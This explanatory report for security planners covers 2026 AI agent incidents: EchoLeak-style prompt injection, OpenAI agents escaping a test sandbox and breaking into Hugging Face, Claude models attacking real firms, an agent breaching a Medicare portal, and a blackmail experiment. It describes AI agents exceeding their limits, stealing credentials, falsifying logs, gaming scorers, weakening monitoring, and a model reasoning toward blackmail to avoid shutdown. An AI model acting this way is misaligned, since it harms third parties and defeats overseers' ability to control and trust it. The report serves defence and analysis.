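Planners who treat EchoLeak as a human attack will look for break-ins and stolen passwords, which it did not involve. If they treat it as AI misbehavior instead, they will test the agent on ordinary work, and it may pass every test because only an outsider's text triggers the failure.

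Microsoft treated EchoLeak as an ordinary software flaw, giving it a severity score and a fix. The fix closed the particular route Aim had found for getting data out. It could not remove the model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text it reads, which is why similar flaws keep turning up in other products.

To estimate the risk, a planner needs a figure from each half of the division: the number of attempts, which depends on attackers, and the model's propensity to follow planted text. If the dental practice received 200 such emails a year and its agent had a 0.5 percent chance of following each one, the chance of at least one hijacking would be about 63 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The consequences would depend on what the agent can reach.

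### Defences that work whatever the cause

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a useful guide to what can be removed from an agent to prevent data theft. An agent can leak data to an attacker if it has access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three stops the theft.

Removing or controlling untrusted text helps only against hijacking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft marks outside text so that the model can treat it as untrusted, and filters for known attacks. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Copilot may then miss something useful, and a dental practice's booking agent that could not read patients' emails would be useless. None of these measures would have stopped the agent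 from splitting the £1,900 bill, because that case involved no planted text.

Limiting an agent's access to private data or its ability to send data out reduces the damage, whether an outsider tricked the agent or it acted unprompted. The booking agent needs the appointment book but not the clinical notes, and it only needs to email addresses already on file. However, the trifecta describes data theft, and the Grok case involved no private data. An outsider can steal money through an agent that reads untrusted text and can make payments. The daily cap at the bank that would have stopped the split bill also limits the loss from a false invoice.

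Requiring a person to approve risky actions also covers both causes, but only if the system recognises the action as risky. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while the software was displaying an answer, with no separate step to approve.

Kurakin and colleagues point to newer designs, such as CaMeL and FIDES, that apply security rules in the software around the model. Whether these designs also protect against threats other than hijacking depends on which rules an organisation sets. For example, a rule that clinical notes never leave the practice stops the agent from sending them whatever prompted it to try, but a rule that text from an outside email can't trigger a payment protects only against the person who wrote the email.

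## AI agents as the source: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. The agents got out of the sandbox and moved through Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, though the company had no part in the test. No outsider steered these agents, whereas in EchoLeak and the Grok payment an outsider wrote the text that steered the agent.

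### The test and the message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

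The trouble began two months earlier. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent in a training run on 12 May could not find a file that its task required. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late May, without OpenAI's permission, they had improvised a message board and found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

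On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the message board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The next day agents got back onto the internet through flaws OpenAI had not yet discovered and started a new message board.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face hosts datasets for AI researchers, and several agents inferred that it might hold material about ExploitGym. On 10 July one of these agents found 14 working login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and it posted them on the message board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose keys to the company's internal systems. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Within another 13 hours they had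 administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected keys to its cloud accounts and its staff messaging system. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which puts the number of actions at about 17,600. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test.

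Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

OpenAI found out that it was the source partly by luck, and could have taken much longer if agents had not also attacked its own systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged a second wave of agents that were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. This activity had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

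### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

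OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small fraction found the board. But of the 533 active on it during the main phase of the attack, over 90 percent took part. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public.

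The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events up to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how much damage the agents had done. The investigators could not run the experimental model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

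The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of computing used for the analysis.

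These limits affect the count of 1,200 less than the findings about motive, because the count closely matches the result of a simple text search for agents that used the board. The findings about motive depend on the AI's reading of the transcripts, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail. The transcripts are not fully reliable either, because the agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions and did so in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. To trace an agent's actions afterwards, an organisation therefore needs to keep its logs where the agent cannot alter them.

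### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) at first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were instead searching Hugging Face for clues to how their work would be scored. Within hours of starting the new message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they spent most of their effort trying to find a way to fool that scorer.

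The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong.

The intrusion gained the agents nothing, because the scorer they were trying to fool did not exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

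A planner who ranks assets by what a criminal could earn from them would have put the agents' target near the bottom. Hugging Face stores many companies' private models and data, which a criminal might have sold or held to ransom, but the agents used their access to look for an archive of test material with almost no resale value. The stolen keys could have given access to much more, and the company had to replace them regardless of why the agents wanted them.

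### Causes

OpenAI traces the behaviour to several causes that reinforced one another, one of which was reward hacking. Training strengthens whichever of a model's approaches earn a high score. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the experimental model. The company had unintentionally rewarded some of the habits that the agents later used against Hugging Face.

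The test also contained tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is higher than the 22 percent that went unsolved, possibly because a model can sometimes get a flag by another route.

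OpenAI gave some of these agents far more computing power than its customers can buy. With a small computing budget, an agent with an impossible task would soon have run out of attempts. The agents rarely gave up, partly because OpenAI had trained the experimental model to persist, and those that worked longest were the most likely to find and use the board.

Agents on the board adopted goals from one another. One agent was about to run commands on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents gave up their chance of passing by ending their own runs early to test ideas that might help the rest.

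Like a hijacked agent, these agents followed instructions from a source with no authority over them, but that source was another agent OpenAI was running, not an outsider. OpenAI did instruct the agents to hack, but only the assigned program and only through the specified weakness. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how clear those limits were.

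Finally, OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it uses on its commercial products. These safeguards include instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions, and filters that block hacking requests. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the rate at which a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

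That is a large improvement, but it might not have been enough at this scale, because one percent of the 700 agents in the attack is seven. According to Wijk and colleagues, a single agent found both the exposed login tokens and the first way into Hugging Face, and the others learned of them through the message board. Fewer agents would probably have worked more slowly, since they divided the work among themselves, but they could still have broken in.

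The causes were less rare than OpenAI suggests when it calls their combination "rare and unexpected". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make sure every task is solvable when training on this scale. Agents set up a message board in May and again in July, after OpenAI had wiped the first one. The agent that started the main July board did not know that others had begun a smaller one a few hours earlier. Because agents did this independently several times in three months, planners should expect it to happen again.

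### The agents that refused

Some agents declined to join. One described the break-in on the message board as "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another posted a message refusing to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Refusals could also be selective. An agent with access to someone's email account proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the stolen tokens and the first way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea because it considered the email social engineering, or manipulation of a person. The others did not send the email, and the attack on the servers continued.

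Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already doing the same. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and one reported an exposed key to the other agents on the message board instead.

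An organisation can't count on AI agents to report one another, as it might with employees, unless it gives them a way to report and trains them to use it. Even then, it would be unwise to depend on their reports. One agent's refusal also protects very little when hundreds of others have the same tools and instructions.

### What Hugging Face got wrong about the attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" but could not identify the agents' model or operator. It considered two explanations, that the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or had used an open-weight model without restrictions. In fact, the model's developer had removed the safeguards for a test. News coverage also assumed an outside attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to "the attacker's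 agents" and described a shift to AI-led hacking.

The mistake was reasonable, and it did not affect most of the defence. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen keys and reported the incident to the police, as it would have against a criminal. But switching off the test would have been the quickest way to stop the agents, and Hugging Face did not know there was a test or whom to call.

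By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, their activity had fallen sharply. Many of the agents, including those that coordinated the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process ended their runs. If so, luck as well as the defenders' skill helped end the intrusion.

Hugging Face had also wrongly assumed that it could use the best commercial models to investigate a breach. When its staff submitted the attack commands for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and the company did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

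The agents that broke in had no such restrictions. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and those safeguards do hinder some attackers. It concludes that defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That suits a company with its own AI hardware and engineers. A small organisation would do better to ask its security contractor in advance which model it would use and whether the model's provider has approved the contractor for such work. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders freer access to its models, but a company would need to apply before a breach.

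Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's conclusion that a capable person could have found the same flaws, which included overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The volume of attempts was new. The agents tried thousands of things that failed, which made the few that worked hard to pick out.

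### The signs OpenAI did not escalate

OpenAI had better information than Hugging Face and more time to act on it.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not make the significance clear to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | Let the run continue |
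| 5 July | An alert after the outage, and evidence that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the known flaw and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Began stopping the tests the same day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

The response of 5 July is the most instructive. OpenAI found a security flaw, fixed it and told Artifactory's maker, as a company should. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. But the fix did not change the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and they found another one within about a day of the tests resuming. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak had the same limitation.

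During a hacking test, staff can also easily dismiss an alert about hacking as a sign that the test is working. This may help explain why staff let the 27 June run continue, though OpenAI does not give its reasons. A plan could deal with this ambiguity by setting a firm limit in advance, such as stopping the run after any contact with a system outside the test, however promising the results.

OpenAI's plan also treated Artifactory as part of the safe interior, when a threat model should have placed it on the trust boundary. The company had isolated each agent's environment, but all the agents shared Artifactory and one set of credentials for it. Artifactory was meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they used it to get online and to communicate.

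OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI models read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already used such monitoring on many training runs but not on this test. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in it. An earlier alert also would not have helped if the staff who received it had let the test continue, as they did in June. OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to such alerts and when they must stop a run.

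### OpenAI's lessons for threat models

OpenAI's main conclusion is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, goes through its steps in order, or is limited by how much one person can keep track of. Agents can work on many attack routes at once and combine several minor weaknesses into a serious one. A planner who rates each weakness separately may therefore judge them all tolerable and miss the combination.

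The formula for independent attempts also leaves out the agents' cooperation, because it treats each agent as starting from nothing. At Hugging Face, the first agent to get in posted its method, and hundreds of others could use it within hours. A better estimate would start with the probability that at least one agent in the group succeeds, then assume that all the others will have what it found. One success does more harm, and does it sooner, than a defender watching a single intruder would expect.

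OpenAI also warns that human attackers will copy such groups of agents, refine them and aim them at targets deliberately. It tells businesses to treat this as a "credible near-term threat". The theft in Taiwan, which took place in the same month and used up to eight agents at a time, supports the warning. Nobody has shown that criminals can run hundreds of agents for days, which would take a great deal of computing. But an attacker would not need that many, because much of the effort of OpenAI's agents went into fooling a scorer that did not exist. A person who knew what to steal could have directed a smaller group straight to it.

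OpenAI recommends mostly old defences: least privilege, separation between systems, and strong identity checks. Its newer advice is to make safeguards independent of one another, so that an agent has to defeat all of them, and to plan for agents attacking the safeguards too. On 19 July agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An organisation that relies on one tool to both monitor and stop an agent could lose both functions at once. OpenAI also recommends using AI agents to test defences continuously. It sells models that can do this, so it has an interest in that advice, but Hugging Face reached a similar view about AI in defence after using a model from one of OpenAI's competitors.

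OpenAI presents these lessons largely as advice about outside attackers. For an organisation that runs its own agents, the more direct lesson is that those agents are also a possible source of threats. OpenAI's agents were in effect insiders at OpenAI before they attacked Hugging Face from outside. They started with legitimate access to Artifactory, and their first message board required no break-in because they used credentials that OpenAI had given them.

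### An attack or a failed containment

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident the first "autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build better defences. The milder title of OpenAI's first announcement described the two companies as partners addressing a "security incident during model evaluation". Willison calls the incident an "accidental attack".

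The choice of words has legal consequences. Schneier asks why US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and adds that an identical intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins is less sure the law applies. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he notes that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

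The comparison with the worm is imperfect because the student deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. The warnings OpenAI missed suggest carelessness rather than intent. Still, "failed containment" is too mild a description of what reached Hugging Face, because it implies a passive leak. The agents searched for stolen passwords and changed their method when someone blocked them, and several noted in their reasoning that they had no authorisation.

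"Attack" is therefore the better term for what happened at Hugging Face, and "failed containment" for what happened at OpenAI. Planners who use only the first term may, like Hugging Face, look for a person who wanted the harm. Those who use only the second may conclude that the problem concerns a few AI laboratories and leave it out of their own plans. But Hugging Face had neither built nor deployed the agents that broke into it. Other companies have been in the same position. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests.

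The dental practice could not have prevented OpenAI's mistakes either, but it can make sure that its passwords are not exposed on the internet, that a stolen key soon stops working, and that urgent alerts reach someone at weekends. The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday, and one of the company's first changes afterwards was to have serious alerts reach an employee within minutes on any day of the week.

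## AI agents that exceeded their task: the Claude test break-ins and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as serious.

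### What Anthropic told the models

All four incidents happened in exercises that the testing company Irregular had built. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a secret string. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. Claude only had to find the open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox.

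The prompts also did not say which systems were off limits. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the developer puts on its released products.

### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to get the string from its fictional target. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. It recognised in its written reasoning that the site was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise's network.

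Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a booby-trapped software package under a name that the fictional company's staff would install. It took about 1,300 more actions to upload the package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. During that time, it tried to register an account and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

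An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. Claude tried to end the task seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

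Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The models had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software around the model. The models' reasoning often described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it was. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now finds two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

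The main evidence comes from reruns in which staff took the record of an incident, changed what the model had seen, and ran the model again from that point. If Mythos 5 had acted because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, signs that it was real should have made it less likely to go ahead. In reruns from the point where it committed to the upload, adding such signs raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without them.

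Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

Mythos 5 could also read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way.

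A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that. Its mistake was therefore about permission, which it had hardly considered. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

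The research model looked best in July because it had stopped on its own, but that was probably luck. When Anthropic reran it from the moment it stopped, it stopped again within ten turns in only 5.5 percent of cases.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the incidents, no cooperation between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It still judged the conduct misaligned, because misalignment doesn't require deceit and Anthropic did not intend its models to harm strangers just because the evidence left some room for doubt. The one faint sign of reticence was that 27 percent of Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm when Anthropic described them as private notes, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

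These findings have limits. The reruns start from a record that already contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. AI graders did most of the scoring, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic is also evaluating its own model, though its revised assessment is less favorable than its first. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

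Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it regrets training Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left them out partly because staff found the version trained without them more usable. Operator error can therefore include how a developer trained a model, as well as how someone configured a test.

### Other tests that reached real companies

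Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, four leading developers have run tests that harmed outsiders, so one company's carelessness can't explain the incidents.

Better isolation would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose.

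### The Medicare portal

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because all of the Claude models had instructions to hack something. But in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website without any such instructions.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June it turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

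The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The AI Incident Database records that the agent got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

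The harm was therefore small, but the warning was slow to arrive.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
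| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, and it knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. It then sent the notice to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. Staff found the notice on a Friday afternoon and began testing the claim on Monday. Security reports from outsiders therefore need the same weekend cover as urgent alerts, and staff need a way to check that the sender is genuine.

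Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure of the breach had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

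### OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents

In September OpenAI began to publish reports of its agents' misconduct. One of the first six was about an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had often discovered them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

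In two of the cases, agents questioned whether they had permission and went ahead anyway. One downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it, after asking several times in its reasoning whether this was ethical. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, reasoning that the wallet's details were public and the funds were "effectively abandoned".

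The hospital case also suggests how such behavior can persist through training. According to Forlini, OpenAI used an AI model to grade the agent's work, and the grader did not consistently treat the break-in as a problem. A grader like that can reward misconduct in training, as OpenAI's scoring did before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. ABC News reported that month that OpenAI had also disclosed that agents weakened its safety monitoring after routine instructions.

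### Telling four explanations apart

These cases support different accounts of why an agent does harm.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error | The harm stops once the operator corrects the setup or the instructions | The internet connection and the broken exit command in Anthropic's tests |
| Mistaken belief about its surroundings | The agent stops when it gets good evidence of where it is | The research model, in part |
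| Reckless pursuit of a task | The agent carries on despite signs of harm or a lack of permission, but its actions all serve the task | Mythos 5 and the hospital data |
| A goal opposed to the operator's | The agent does things its task does not need, works against its overseers, and does so across different tasks | None of the four Claude incidents |

Anthropic's badly configured test and Mythos 5's recklessness both help explain the incident. Nobody outside would have been harmed without the open connection, but a more careful model would have stopped when it found that connection.

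Concealment alone doesn't show that an agent has a goal opposed to its user's, because the agent may hide a shortcut just to get its work accepted. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the summer's disclosures, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intention. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, but no agent in those cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. Stronger evidence would be an agent giving up success at its task to gain access or weaken oversight, and doing so again on unrelated tasks.

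An agent's explanation is not enough to establish the cause of an incident, as Anthropic learned between July and September. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the organisations using agents keep information for investigators, and it treats an agent's reasoning and tool use as important clues to the cause. Investigators can also test the agent's stated reasoning by rerunning the incident, but they need access to the same model and a detailed record of what it saw.

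A small organisation can run a simple version of this test. The dental practice could give a copy of its agent the £1,900 bill again, using fake money and a rule that clearly says the £500 limit applies to the whole bill. If the agent now leaves the bill for the manager, the problem was probably unclear instructions. If it finds another way to pay, the agent is reckless, and rewording the rule won't be enough.

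### Whether a security plan needs to know

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks the cause of these incidents matters little. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written the day after Anthropic's July disclosure, he calls them more a problem of containment than of attackers and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. He is right about the victims, because Services Australia and Hugging Face each had to fix its own flaws whatever had led the agents to them.

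The cause matters more to the organisation running the agent, because it affects which remedies will last. Correcting a setting fixes an operator's error. Clearer instructions help with a mistaken belief but are unreliable against recklessness. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90 percent of reruns. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped in only 40 percent. A rule that an agent reads at the start of a long job may therefore have little effect by the end.

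Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews agents' records afterwards and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An agent can mislead a monitor without intending to, so a security plan should include at least one check that looks only at actions.

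Many of the reckless agents had run into an obstacle, such as a missing target or a blocked website, so operators can easily reduce the risk by giving agents a way to stop. When Anthropic reran the research model with a working command for abandoning the task and a promise of no penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The dental practice could likewise let its agent mark a bill as "can't pay" and treat that as a finished job.

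An agent with a goal opposed to its operator's might ignore such a way out, or behave well until it had a better opportunity. Months without an incident would then be poor evidence that it was safe. A planner who can't rule this out should base the agent's access on the damage it could do, even if its record is good.

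## Measuring how often models act against instructions: the blackmail experiment and later tests

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can act against their instructions, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks agents finished without trouble over the same period.

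Even when a company has complete records, the rate it calculates depends on which records it counts. The break-ins by Claude models come to one in 47,000 records in Anthropic's first search, which covered only hacking tests, and one in 120 million in its wider search, which included many runs unrelated to hacking. Neither rate applies to an agent that pays a dental practice's bills.

Researchers therefore try to measure propensity directly. They put a model in an invented situation where misconduct would help it, run the situation many times, and count how often it misbehaves.

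### The blackmail experiment of 2025

The best-known measurement of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models. The researchers gave each model control of an email account in a simulated company, then threatened its goals or continued operation, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025).

In the scenario that made the news, the model reads emails showing that the company will soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post named after the study.

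The second source of pressure was a conflict between the goal the company had given the model and what the company now wanted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the model's reasoning from a version with both pressures. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and a manager called Kyle was about to shut it down. The model wrote that using Kyle's affair against him "could be considered blackmail", but that it could not serve its goal if it no longer existed.

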